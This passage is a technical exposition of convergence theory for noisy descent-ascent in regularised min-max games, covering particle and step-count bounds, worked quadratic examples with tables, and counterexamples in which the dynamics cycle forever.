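$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}\|Z-Z'\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\langle Z-Z',\,b(Z)-b(Z')\rangle\le-2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|Z-Z'\|^2,$$

where $b$ is the velocity field of the noiseless game and the inequality is the one that made plain descent-ascent contract. Now pair the starting points so that their mean squared distance is as small as possible. It then equals the squared Wasserstein distance at time 0. At later times the pairing may no longer be the best one, but it still gives an upper bound, so

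$$W_2(\mu_t,\mu'_t)^2+W_2(\nu_t,\nu'_t)^2\le e^{-2\alpha t}\big(W_2(\mu_0,\mu'_0)^2+W_2(\nu_0,\nu'_0)^2\big).$$

If the second copy starts at the regularised equilibrium, it stays there and the first copy converges to that equilibrium. This argument doesn't bound the duality gap directly, because two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance and still have an infinite KL divergence.

Conger and colleagues had already proved this contraction in their 2024 paper, using a formula for the derivative of the Wasserstein distance, and mentioned the coupling argument as an alternative. They also showed that the mean squared speed decays as $e^{-2\alpha t}$, which is the Fisher information bound in other notation. Cai and colleagues, in the version published at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, credit them with settling Wang and Chizat's open problem for strongly convex-strongly concave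 payoffs in continuous time. Cai and colleagues' newer results concern finite populations and finite steps.

The earlier theorem is broader. It allows the two players to have different temperatures, and one temperature can be zero if the player with that temperature starts at a single point. This covers the intended application, in which a single classifier faces a population of people who alter their data, for example in loan applications, in response to its decisions. The theorem also allows each player a penalty on its own choices, and only the combined curvature of payoff and penalty has to be positive. The $xy$ game qualifies if each player has a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the square of its own number. The theorem also proves that an equilibrium exists on unbounded domains, which Glicksberg's theorem does not cover. The contraction forces all solutions toward a common limit,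 and that limit is an equilibrium.

The 2025 paper on multispecies flows extends the exponential convergence to any number of players and to games that aren't zero-sum. This matters for GANs, which in practice are usually not zero-sum. In such games, the players can diverge even if each cost is strongly convex in its owner's variable. Suppose one player minimises $x^2/2+2xy$ over $x$ and the other minimises $y^2/2+2xy$ over $y$. If they start from $x=-y\neq0$, gradient steps by both players drive them apart exponentially. The interaction terms, which would cancel in a zero-sum game, add up here and outweigh the curvature, so one has to check strong monotonicity for the whole system of players.

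### A game that can be solved by hand

Quadratic payoffs show all of this explicitly. Take

$$V(x,y)=\frac{x^2}{2}+2xy-\frac{3y^2}{2},$$

with $x$ and $y$ single numbers. It curves upward by 1 in $x$ and downward by 3 in $y$, so $\alpha=1$. Against an adversary with mean $n$, the learner's averaged payoff is $x^2/2+2nx$ plus a constant, and its best response is a Gaussian with mean $-2n$ and variance $\tau$. Against a learner with mean $m$, the adversary's best response is a Gaussian with mean $2m/3$ and variance $\tau/3$. These agree only if both means are zero, so the regularised equilibrium is

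$$\mu^*=\mathcal{N}(0,\tau),\qquad\nu^*=\mathcal{N}(0,\tau/3).$$

Averaging the Langevin equations removes the noise and leaves

$$\dot m=-m-2n,\qquad\dot n=2m-3n.$$

The matrix of this system has eigenvalues $-2\pm i\sqrt3$, so the means spiral into the origin with a period of about 3.6, and their distance from it shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. The variances don't depend on the opponent. The learner's variance approaches $\tau$ like $e^{-2t}$, and the adversary's approaches $\tau/3$ like $e^{-6t}$. The temperature affects how wide the populations are but not the path of their means.

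When the variances already have their equilibrium values, the duality gap is $\tfrac76m^2+\tfrac72n^2$. This equals the gap of the game without entropy at $(m,n)$ and doesn't depend on $\tau$. The table tracks the players starting from $m=3$ and $n=0$, alongside the theorem's bound, which starts at 22.5 and decays as $e^{-2t}$.

| Time | Learner's mean | Adversary's mean | Duality gap | Bound on the gap |
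|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 4.98 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 3.05 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.006 | 0.41 |

At first the adversary moves away from its equilibrium mean, because its best response to a learner at 3 is centred on 2. It turns back as the learner approaches zero. By time 2 the gap is about 70 times smaller than the bound, because the gap shrinks like $e^{-4t}$ apart from the oscillation.

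The theorem underestimates the convergence rate here because it uses only the weaker of the two curvatures. If $2xy$ is replaced by $cxy$, the eigenvalues become $-2\pm\sqrt{1-c^2}$. With no interaction, at $c=0$, the learner's mean decays like $e^{-t}$, the rate that the theorem guarantees in distance. Once $c$ exceeds 1, the players' means rotate, which exposes both to both curvatures, and they decay at the average rate of 2. In continuous time, increasing $c$ further leaves this rate unchanged and only raises the angular speed of the rotation, $\sqrt{c^2-1}$. An algorithm with finite steps, however, has to take smaller steps to follow a faster rotation.

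## How many particles and steps does the guarantee need?

No computer can run the dynamics in the convergence theorem, because each player has infinitely many candidates and moves in continuous time. An implementation gives each player $N$ candidates, called particles, and updates them in steps. Both changes shift the distribution the players settle into. Cai and colleagues bound this shift, and their bounds show how many particles and steps are enough for a chosen accuracy.

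### From a distribution to N particles

With $N$ particles per player, an average over the opponent's particles replaces the expectation over its distribution:

$$dX^i_t=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\nabla_xV(X^i_t,Y^j_t)\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,dW^i_t,$$
$$dY^i_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\nabla_yV(X^j_t,Y^i_t)\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,dW'^{\,i}_t.$$

The particle system is noisy descent-ascent for one large game with payoff $\frac1N\sum_{i,j}V(x^i,y^j)$, where the learner controls all the $x^i$ and the adversary all the $y^j$. The second derivatives between different learner particles are zero, and the second derivative in a single $x^i$ is an average of $\nabla^2_{xx}V$, so it is at least $\alpha$. Likewise, the second derivatives between different adversary particles are zero, and the second derivative in a single $y^j$ is at most $-\alpha$. The large game is therefore strongly convex-strongly concave with the same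 $\alpha$ for every $N$. Two copies of the system driven by the same noise approach each other at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$, so the particles converge to a unique stationary distribution at a rate that does not get worse as $N$ grows.

That stationary distribution is not quite the equilibrium. At the regularised equilibrium, the $2N$ particles would be independent, with joint distribution

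$$\pi_N=(\mu^*)^{\otimes N}\otimes(\nu^*)^{\otimes N}.$$

In the particle system, all the learner's particles respond to the same $N$ opponents. If those opponents lie slightly to one side, they pull every learner particle the same way, so the learner's particles become correlated.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose all particles are independent draws from the equilibrium. Each learner particle averages $N$ gradients instead of using their expectation. The resulting error has mean zero and a mean square of at most $L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\nu^*)/N$, because the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the opponent. Summed over the $N$ learner particles, the mean square error is at most $L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\nu^*)$, which doesn't depend on $N$. Adding the adversary's side gives a total of at most $L^2\sigma_*^2$, where $\sigma_*^2=\mathrm{Var}(\mu^*)+\mathrm{Var}(\nu^*)$ is at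 most $2\tau d/\alpha$.

To find out how far this error pushes the system, Cai and colleagues run the particles $Z$ next to $N$ independent copies $\bar Z$ of the infinite-population dynamics, started at equilibrium and driven by the same noise. The curvature pulls $Z$ toward $\bar Z$, while the sampling error pushes them apart:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}\|Z-\bar Z\|^2\le-\frac{3\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|Z-\bar Z\|^2+\frac{2L^2}{\alpha}\sigma_*^2.$$

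The squared distance therefore settles at or below $4L^2\sigma_*^2/(3\alpha^2)$, which the theorem rounds up to $2L^2\sigma_*^2/\alpha^2$. The first term is essential. *Large-scale concentration and relaxation for mean-field Langevin particle systems* (2025) explains that, for particle systems in general, the classical estimate allows the distance to the infinite-population limit to grow exponentially in time. A bound that holds at all times therefore needs extra structure, which strong curvature provides here. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) gives a local result without such curvature, and its approximate long-time rate is also independent of $N$.

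The bound in KL divergence takes more work, because the particles are correlated away from equilibrium and their gradient errors no longer cancel so neatly. The proof compares them with auxiliary equilibrium samples to recover the cancellation, at the cost of a term proportional to the squared Wasserstein distance. It also uses the fact that $\pi_N$ has the same log-Sobolev constant, $\alpha/\tau$, for every $N$. With $\rho_t$ the joint distribution of all the particles, the result is

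$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi_N)\le e^{-\alpha t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi_N)+\frac{2L^2}{\alpha\tau}W_2(\rho_0,\pi_N)^2\Big)+\frac{4L^4}{\alpha^3\tau}\sigma_*^2.$$

The last term is the bias that remains no matter how long the system runs. It does not depend on $N$, even though it compares distributions over $2N$ particles.

### Why one may divide by N

A user usually cares about a single particle. Cai and colleagues define the "average particle" as the pair $(X^I,Y^I)$, where $I$ is an index chosen uniformly at random. The name is a little misleading, since the definition doesn't average positions.

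The KL divergence of the whole system splits exactly into two parts. One is the mutual information between the pairs $(X^i,Y^i)$, which measures how dependent they are. The other is the sum of the divergences of the individual pairs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi_N)=\text{mutual information}+\sum_{i=1}^N\mathrm{KL}(\rho^i_t\,\|\,\mu^*\otimes\nu^*).$$

The split works because $\pi_N$ is a product, so its logarithm is a sum over pairs. Mutual information is never negative, and dropping it leaves an upper bound on the sum. KL divergence is also convex, so the divergence of a randomly chosen pair is at most the average over pairs. Dividing the bound for the whole system by $N$ therefore gives a valid bound for the average particle, and its bias is at most

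$$\frac{4L^4}{\alpha^3\tau N}\sigma_*^2\le\frac{8dL^4}{\alpha^4N}.$$

The temperature cancels in the second form because the equilibrium widens in proportion to the temperature. By Talagrand's inequality, a fixed KL error therefore corresponds to a smaller distance at low temperature.

This guarantee covers the distribution of one random pair over many runs. It does not ensure that the $N$ particles of a single run approximate the equilibrium distribution closely, and in high dimension they can't. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (Arnese and Lacker, 2026) uses a known lower bound on the Wasserstein distance between a $d$-dimensional Gaussian and any distribution on $N$ points. This bound shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$, so for $d=10$, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many points. The dynamics need far fewer particles because they use only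 averages of gradients.

### The exact error in the quadratic game

The game $V=\frac{x^2}{2}+2xy-\frac{3y^2}{2}$ is simple enough to compute the bias exactly and compare it with the bound. Write $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ for the averages of the two players' particles. They obey

$$d\bar X=(-\bar X-2\bar Y)\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau/N}\,dB,\qquad d\bar Y=(2\bar X-3\bar Y)\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau/N}\,dB',$$

with independent Brownian motions $B$ and $B'$. Let $a$ and $c$ be the stationary variances of $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$, and $b$ their covariance. Setting the rates of change of these three quantities to zero gives

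$$a+2b=\frac{\tau}{N},\qquad 3c-2b=\frac{\tau}{N},\qquad a=2b+c.$$

The solution is $a=\frac{5\tau}{7N}$, $b=\frac{\tau}{7N}$ and $c=\frac{3\tau}{7N}$. If the particles were independent, $a$ would be $\tau/N$, $b$ would be zero and $c$ would be $\frac{\tau}{3N}$. So the interaction makes the learner's average fluctuate less than it would with independent particles, and the adversary's average fluctuate more.

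The deviation of a particle from its own population's average doesn't involve the opponent at all. Its variance is $\tau(1-\frac1N)$ for the learner and $\frac{\tau}{3}(1-\frac1N)$ for the adversary. Adding the variances of the averages gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(X^i)=\tau\Big(1-\frac{2}{7N}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y^i)=\frac{\tau}{3}\Big(1+\frac{2}{7N}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X^i,Y^j)=\frac{\tau}{7N}.$$

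With 100 particles per player, both variances are within 0.3% of their equilibrium values.

All these distributions are Gaussian with mean zero, so the KL divergences have closed forms. The divergence for one pair is $-\frac12\log\big(1-\frac{1}{7N^2}\big)$, or about $\frac{1}{14N^2}$. The divergence for the whole system is $\frac12\log\frac76\approx0.077$ for every $N$, which is consistent with the theorem's result that the total bias need not grow with $N$.

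The matrix of second derivatives of $V$ has eigenvalues $-1\pm2\sqrt2$, so $L=1+2\sqrt2\approx3.83$ and $L^4\approx215$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma_*^2=\frac43\tau$, the theorem's bound on the average particle is about $1146/N$.

| Particles per player | Exact KL of one pair | Exact KL of the whole system, divided by N | Theorem's bound for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 1146 |
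| 10 | 0.00071 | 0.0077 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.0000071 | 0.00077 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000071 | 0.000077 | 1.15 |

At 100 particles, the bound is 1.6 million times too large. A factor of about 15,000 comes from the constants, which must hold for every payoff with the same $\alpha$ and $L$. For instance, the proof uses $L$, which bounds all second derivatives of $V$, but only the mixed derivatives matter when a player misjudges its opponent, and they equal 2 here.

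The remaining factor of about 100 comes from dividing by $N$, which drops the mutual information between particles. At $N=100$, this mutual information makes up more than 99% of the whole system's divergence, so nearly all the error is in the correlations between particles. Each particle's own distribution is almost exactly right.

Other work suggests that this second loss is avoidable. *Sharp uniform-in-time propagation of chaos* (Lacker and Le Flem, 2022) proves that, for a class of interacting particle systems, the KL error of $k$ particles out of $N$ is of order $(k/N)^2$ at all times, whereas the divided bound gives only $k/N$. Arnese and Lacker extended the result to more general interactions, assuming that the dynamics pull any two copies together at some rate $\lambda$ and that the squared strength of the interaction is below $\lambda^2/3$. In a min-max game with $\lambda=\alpha$,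 the second condition requires the mixed derivatives of $V$ to stay below about $0.58\alpha$. The quadratic game violates this condition because its mixed derivative is $2\alpha$, but its error still falls like $1/N^2$. Arnese and Lacker doubt that the condition is necessary, but whether it can be removed is an open problem.

### Finite steps

The algorithm replaces continuous time with steps of size $\eta$:

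$$x^i_{k+1}=x^i_k-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N\nabla_xV(x^i_k,y^j_k)+\sqrt{2\tau\eta}\,\zeta^i_k,$$

where $\zeta^i_k$ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. The adversary's update is the same with a plus sign before the gradient term.

During each step, a particle keeps using the gradient from where the step began, even though the noise alone moves it a mean squared distance of $2\tau\eta d$. The resulting gradient error comes from the particle's own movement, so adding opponents doesn't reduce it. The error per particle therefore stays constant as $N$ grows, and the total error grows in proportion to $N$.

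For step sizes up to $\alpha/(64L^2)$, Cai and colleagues bound the KL divergence of the whole system after $k$ steps by

$$e^{-\alpha\eta k}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi_N)+\frac{9L^2}{\alpha\tau}W_2(\rho_0,\pi_N)^2\Big)+\frac{45L^4}{\alpha^3\tau}\big(\sigma_*^2+55\,\eta\tau dN\big).$$

Dividing by $N$ as before and letting $k$ go to infinity, they get for the average particle

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\frac{45L^4}{\alpha^3\tau N}\sigma_*^2+\frac{2475\,\eta dL^4}{\alpha^3}.$$

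Adding particles reduces only the first term. The second is proportional to the step size times the number of parameters, and only smaller steps reduce it.

This bound is loose in the quadratic game too. With infinitely many particles, the algorithm settles at variances $\tau/(1-\frac{\eta}{2})$ for the learner and $\frac{\tau}{3}/(1-\frac{3\eta}{2})$ for the adversary. The resulting KL error is about $0.6\eta^2$, whereas the bound is proportional to $\eta$. At the largest step size the theorem allows, about 0.001, the exact error is below $10^{-6}$ and the bound is 567.

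### The counts

Cai and colleagues combine these bounds into a recipe that brings the average particle within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium:

1. Run plain descent-ascent from the origin, without noise, for $4(L/\alpha)^2\log\frac{\alpha^3\|z^*\|^2}{\tau dL^2}$ steps, to get close to the pure equilibrium $z^*$.
2. Draw $N$ particles per player from a Gaussian centred on the result, with variance $\tau/L$ in each coordinate.
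3. Run the noisy algorithm with

$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon\alpha^3}{7500\,dL^4},\qquad N\ge\frac{270\,d}{\varepsilon}\Big(\frac L\alpha\Big)^4,\qquad k\ge\frac{7500\,d}{\varepsilon}\Big(\frac L\alpha\Big)^4\log\Big(\frac{684\,d}{\varepsilon}\Big(\frac L\alpha\Big)^6\Big).$$

The table evaluates the last step for $\varepsilon=0.1$. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of that size means the probability of any event differs from its equilibrium value by at most 0.22.

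| Parameters per player | Condition number | Particles per player | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 27,000 | 8.3 million |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |

No one could run the algorithm at the size in the last row, where each particle is a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards. Storing one player's population at four bytes per parameter would take about 100 exabytes. Every step would also pair each learner particle with each adversary particle, for about $7\times10^{26}$ pairs. Using a random subset of opponents would take less computation, but it adds an error that the theorem does not cover.

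These counts are sufficient but not necessary, as the first row shows. A condition number of 1 means $L=\alpha$, so the curvature within each player's own variables already reaches the limit on second derivatives, and the mixed derivatives must be zero. The players therefore don't affect each other, and a single particle per player has no sampling bias, although the recipe gives 27,000.

In the quadratic game, the recipe requires about 580,000 particles per player and 270 million steps to reach an error of 0.1. But solving the covariance equation for the discrete algorithm shows that one particle per player with a step size of 0.01 settles at an error of 0.079 within a few hundred steps when started from the origin.

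High dimension alone doesn't require astronomical numbers of particles either. In a game made of a million independent copies of the quadratic game, each player has a million parameters. The copies' errors add up to about $10^6/(14N^2)$ in continuous time, so roughly 850 particles per player bring the total below 0.1. The continuous-time theorem requires 11 billion. We shouldn't expect every payoff to behave this well, but the example shows that the theorem is a poor guide to the number actually needed.

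The particle and step counts depend on $d$ and $\varepsilon$ only through $d/\varepsilon$, so a million-parameter network needs no more particles or steps than a ten-parameter one if the allowed error grows in proportion to $d$. But then an allowed total KL error of 0.1 for the ten-parameter network becomes 10,000 for the million-parameter one. Such a bound keeps the error per parameter small but barely constrains how the parameters behave together, which determines what the network does.

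The first stage of the recipe takes far fewer steps than the last. With a condition number of 10, it takes 400 steps times a logarithm, which is about 8,300 steps even if the squared distance from the origin to $z^*$ is a billion times the tolerance $\tau dL^2/\alpha^3$. The hundreds of billions of steps that follow only give the particles the right spread around the resulting point.

Both stages require $\alpha$ to be positive. For fixed $L$, halving $\alpha$ multiplies the required number of particles by 16 and the number of steps by slightly more than 16. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, both counts go to infinity, and at zero the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of particles.

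## What happens when the payoff is not strongly convex-concave?

Without strong curvature, the dynamics can cycle forever and never reach the equilibrium. Whether they converge depends on the temperature and on where the players start.

In 2024, Wang and Chizat asked whether the dynamics converge for every smooth payoff and every positive temperature when the players choose from a torus. A torus is a box whose opposite sides are joined, so it is bounded but has no edge. They still listed the question as open in February 2026. Two months later, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien showed with a counterexample that the dynamics do not always converge.

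### Why convergence looked likely

On a torus, the regularised equilibrium exists and is unique for every smooth payoff. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the dynamics converge, they converge to that equilibrium. The dynamics can therefore fail to reach it only by not converging.

A second reason was the log-Sobolev inequality. Gradient descent on a single function $f$ converges exponentially if $f$ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which requires that for some constant $C$ and every $z$,

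$$f(z)-\min f\le C\,\|\nabla f(z)\|^2.$$

A PL function may curve downward in places, but it has no flat spots away from its minimum. The log-Sobolev inequality is the same condition for distributions. Against a fixed opponent, it bounds the learner's possible gain, $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$, by $1/(2c\tau)$ times the squared slope, $\tau^2I(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$. On a torus the payoff is bounded, so the inequality holds with the same constant $c$ for all best responses of both players. Each player would therefore converge exponentially against any fixed opponent.

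Wang and Chizat pointed to finite-dimensional games in which both players satisfy a PL inequality but descent-ascent does not seem to converge in simulations. They also mentioned a functional whose descent-ascent flow cycles even though it is convex-concave in both the linear and the displacement sense. That functional lacks the strong curvature that the convergence theorem assumes.

The answer was already known to be yes at high temperature. Wang and Chizat give two sufficient conditions. The first is that the temperature exceeds a constant times the largest gradient of $V$. The second is that it exceeds a constant times the larger of the bound on the mixed second derivatives and the range $R=\max V-\min V$. Each constant depends only on the domain.

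Such temperatures make the equilibrium nearly useless for selecting good candidates. By the Gibbs formula, each player's highest equilibrium density is at most $e^{R/\tau}$ times its lowest. If $\tau$ is at least $R$, a player therefore samples its best networks at most 2.7 times as often as its worst. Useful temperatures are much lower, where the question was still open.

### A game that circles forever

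Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien's counterexample has one number per player:

$$V(x,y)=\kappa xy+w(x)-w(y),\qquad w(z)=\frac{z^4}{12}-\frac{z^2}{2},\qquad\kappa\ge1.$$

The first term is the $xy$ game, with coupling strength $\kappa$. The learner's own term, $w(x)$, has two minima at $x=\pm\sqrt3$, separated by a barrier of height $3/4$ at zero. The adversary's term is $-w(y)$, which has maxima at $y=\pm\sqrt3$. The curvature in $x$ is $x^2-1$, which is negative between $-1$ and $1$, so the payoff is not convex in $x$ there.

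This game has no pure equilibrium. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, where the learner sits on top of its hill and would gain by moving either way. The regularised equilibrium is easy to find, however. Changing the signs of both $x$ and $y$ leaves $V$ unchanged, so the unique equilibrium must be symmetric, and both players have mean zero. The coupling then averages out, and both densities are proportional to

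$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{x^2/2-x^4/12}{\tau}\Big).$$

At equilibrium and low temperature, each player splits its population equally between the two valleys. The coupling strength doesn't affect this equilibrium, but it determines whether the players reach it.

Start with no noise and with all of a player's candidates at one point, $m$ for the learner and $n$ for the adversary. They move according to

$$\dot m=-\kappa n+m-\frac{m^3}{3},\qquad \dot n=\kappa m+n-\frac{n^3}{3}.$$

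The coupling cancels from the squared distance to the origin, $r^2=m^2+n^2$, just as in the $xy$ game:

$$\frac{d}{dt}r^2=2r^2-\frac23(m^4+n^4).$$

Since $m^4+n^4$ lies between $r^4/2$ and $r^4$, the players move outward when $r^2<3$ and inward when $r^2>6$. Every path except the one that stays at the origin therefore ends up in the ring $3\le r^2\le 6$. Inside the ring, the players rotate at an angular speed between $\kappa-\frac12$ and $\kappa+\frac12$, so they never stop. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for flows in the plane therefore guarantees a closed orbit. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien show that there is only one and that it attracts every path that starts away from the origin. As $\kappa$ grows, the orbit approaches a circle of radius 2.

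One might expect noise to spread the candidates over both valleys, which would bring the means back to zero. To see why this need not happen, write $\tilde X=X-m$ for a candidate's deviation from its population's mean. The coupling pushes all the learner's candidates by the same amount, $-\kappa n$, so it doesn't affect $\tilde X$. To leading order in the deviation, the variance obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}(X)\approx2(1-m^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\tau.$$

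The population spreads out while its mean crosses the hill, where $m^2<1$, and contracts while its mean is further out. The closed orbit is unchanged by a quarter turn, so $m^2$ and $n^2$ have the same average over it. Their sum is always at least 3, so each averages at least $3/2$, and contraction outweighs spreading over a full turn. For fast orbits, the average of $m^2$ is close to 2, and the variance settles near $\tau$. At low temperature, each population therefore stays in a narrow bump as it travels around the orbit.

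Small errors could still build up over many turns. The spread of the population disturbs the motion of the mean by an amount that goes to zero with the spread, while the means return to the orbit at a rate that doesn't shrink as $\kappa$ grows. The proof uses induction on the turns to rule out a build-up. If the variances and the distance of the means from the orbit are below certain bounds at the start of a turn, they are below the same bounds at the end.

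By the theorem, for any tolerance $\delta$, if we take $\kappa$ large enough and then $\tau$ small enough, players who start at a point on the orbit stay within mean squared distance $\delta$ of a point moving along it, for all time. Any sufficiently concentrated pair of populations whose means start close enough to the orbit will also circle forever.

Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien also simulated the game with 500 particles per player and $\kappa=1.5$. They started both populations near the origin, with means $-0.2$ and $0.4$ and variance $0.25$, and ran the simulation to time 20. At $\tau=0.25$, the means and variances settled into an apparently periodic motion, with the particles close to the noiseless orbit. At $\tau=0.5$, they became constant, and the particles formed four clumps, one for each combination of valleys, as the equilibrium predicts. (The printed equation for the simulation has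 a minus sign in front of the adversary's coupling, which must be a misprint. With that sign, both players would descend the same function and could not cycle.)

The theorem gives no explicit thresholds for $\kappa$ and $\tau$. The simulation suggests that $\kappa$ need not be very large or $\tau$ very small, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem. The noiseless players complete only three to six turns by time 20, so a very slow decay of the oscillation would be hard to see.

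The counterexample uses the whole plane, while the original question concerned a torus. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system*, by Seo, Shin, Monmarché and Choi, extends the counterexample to the torus by replacing $x$ in the payoff with $\ell\sin(x/\ell)$, and $y$ likewise, which makes the payoff periodic. For large $\ell$ this barely changes the game near the orbit, and the extra terms, of order $1/\ell^2$, are too small to stop the cycling. Convergence can therefore fail even on a bounded domain. It can also fail with more parameters, because the cycle remains when one adds coordinates that don't interact with the original two.

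### Cycles around a pure equilibrium

The double-well game has no pure equilibrium, but descent-ascent can also cycle in games that have one. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructs a smooth payoff on a square with a pure equilibrium at the origin. Each player's objective satisfies a PL inequality with a constant that does not depend on the opponent's strategy. Plain descent-ascent still follows closed loops around the equilibrium from a whole region of starting points.

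The PL inequality allows this because it restricts curvature only where a player's slope is zero. Mourrat proves that a smooth, non-constant function on a closed interval satisfies the inequality exactly when it curves upward at every point of zero slope, so it may curve downward elsewhere. By contrast, the convergence proof for strongly convex-concave payoffs requires the payoff to curve upward for the minimizing player and downward for the maximizing player all along the line between two runs, including where neither player is near its best response.

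Near the origin, his payoff is $\frac\gamma2x^2+xy-\frac\gamma2y^2$ with $\gamma\approx0.253$, which is strongly convex-strongly concave, so players who start there spiral in. Further out, he bends the level lines of the payoff so that descent-ascent preserves the quantity

$$3x^4+4x^3y+6x^2y^2-4xy^3+3y^4.$$

Its level sets are closed curves around the origin, and players who start on one stay on it.

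Strong convexity for one player doesn't help either. Let $f$ be this payoff and replace it by $F=e^{\beta f}/\beta$ with $\beta>0$. The gradient of $F$ is $e^{\beta f}\nabla f$, so the players follow the same paths at a different speed, and the loops survive. But the curvature in $x$ becomes

$$\partial_x^2F=\big(\partial_x^2f+\beta(\partial_xf)^2\big)e^{\beta f}.$$

Where $\partial_xf$ is zero, the PL condition makes the first term positive. Elsewhere on the square, a large $\beta$ makes the second term dominate. The new payoff is therefore strongly convex in $x$ and still satisfies a PL inequality in $y$, but descent-ascent still cycles. So making the learner's problem strongly convex with a penalty doesn't guarantee convergence if the adversary's problem satisfies only a PL inequality.

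This result applies to single points rather than populations, and only in continuous time. Mourrat expects it to carry over to finite steps but doesn't prove that. The result still explains why the log-Sobolev inequality was not enough in the lifted game. Both inequalities describe how quickly a player improves against a fixed opponent, and neither controls what happens when both players move together.

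### How entropy supplies curvature at the equilibrium

Near the regularised equilibrium, however, every smooth payoff on a torus has the right displacement curvature, even if $V$ itself curves the wrong way.

To measure this curvature, keep the adversary at $\nu^*$ and move each of the learner's candidates from $x$ to $x+su(x)$, where $u$ is the gradient of some function. At $s=0$, the second derivative of the regularised payoff is

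$$\int\Big(\tau\|\nabla u\|^2+u^\top\nabla^2\bar V_{\nu^*}u\Big)\mu^*\,dx
=\tau\int\Big(\nabla\!\cdot u-\frac{u\cdot\nabla\bar V_{\nu^*}}{\tau}\Big)^2\mu^*\,dx.$$

The left side is the sum of the contributions from entropy and payoff, and the payoff's contribution can be negative. Integrating by parts and using $\mu^* \propto e^{-\bar V_{\nu^*}/\tau}$ gives the right side, which is an integral of a square, so the total is never negative.

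In the double-well game, shifting the whole population equally ($u=1$) leaves the entropy unchanged, and the curvature is the average of $X^2-1$. For a narrow population on top of the hill, this is about $-1$, so a shift lowers the payoff. For the equilibrium population, which is mostly near $\pm\sqrt3$, it is about 2 at low temperature. Entropy helps only indirectly, by keeping the population spread over both valleys, where the payoff curves upward.

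To get exponential convergence, the curvature must be bounded away from zero. This follows from the Poincaré inequality, which holds with constant $c_P$ if every function $h$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\mu^*}(h)\le\frac1{c_P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}\|\nabla h\|^2.$$

The best Poincaré constant is at least as large as the best log-Sobolev constant. The curvature is then at least $\tau c_P$ times the mean squared displacement, and the same holds for the adversary with the sign reversed. Seo and colleagues stress that adding entropy does not always have this effect. In problems with a single interacting population, a stationary distribution can be unstable even with entropy. Stability here also relies on each player's distribution being a best response to the other's.

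### Convergence from nearby starting points

Seo and colleagues prove that for every smooth payoff on a torus there is some $\delta>0$ such that the players converge exponentially if

$$W_2(\mu_0,\mu^*)+W_2(\nu_0,\nu^*)<\delta.$$

The proof first shows that the curvature at the equilibrium persists, with a slightly smaller constant, for all pairs of densities close enough to it. As long as the players' distributions form such a pair, the proof for strongly convex-concave games applies almost unchanged. But a distribution can be close to the equilibrium in Wasserstein distance without having a density, for instance if it consists of many separate points. So the proof lets the dynamics run for one unit of time, during which the noise smooths the distributions. $\delta$ is small enough that they can't drift too far from the equilibrium in that time, and afterwards they only get closer to it.

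The convergence rate can be any number below the smaller of the two players' values of $\tau c_P$. On a torus with sides of length 1, Seo and colleagues bound this value from below, which in terms of the temperature $\tau$ gives

$$\tau c_P\ge4\pi^2\tau e^{-R/\tau},$$

where $R$ is again the range of the payoff. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters except through $R$, but it falls very quickly with the temperature. The table evaluates it for $R=1$, next to the largest possible ratio between the highest and lowest equilibrium density.

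| Temperature | Largest density ratio | Guaranteed rate near equilibrium | Time to cut the distance tenfold at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 15 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.053 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.00018 | 13,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 570 million |

The dynamics may therefore take extremely long to reach an equilibrium that strongly favours good candidates, even from a nearby start. These are worst-case figures, and convergence can be much faster when the payoff has no separate valleys.

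Wang and Chizat independently proved a similar result in 2026, with a different measure of closeness. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative error of a density,

$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu^*)=\int\Big(\frac{\mu(x)}{\mu^*(x)}-1\Big)^2\mu^*(x)\,dx.$$

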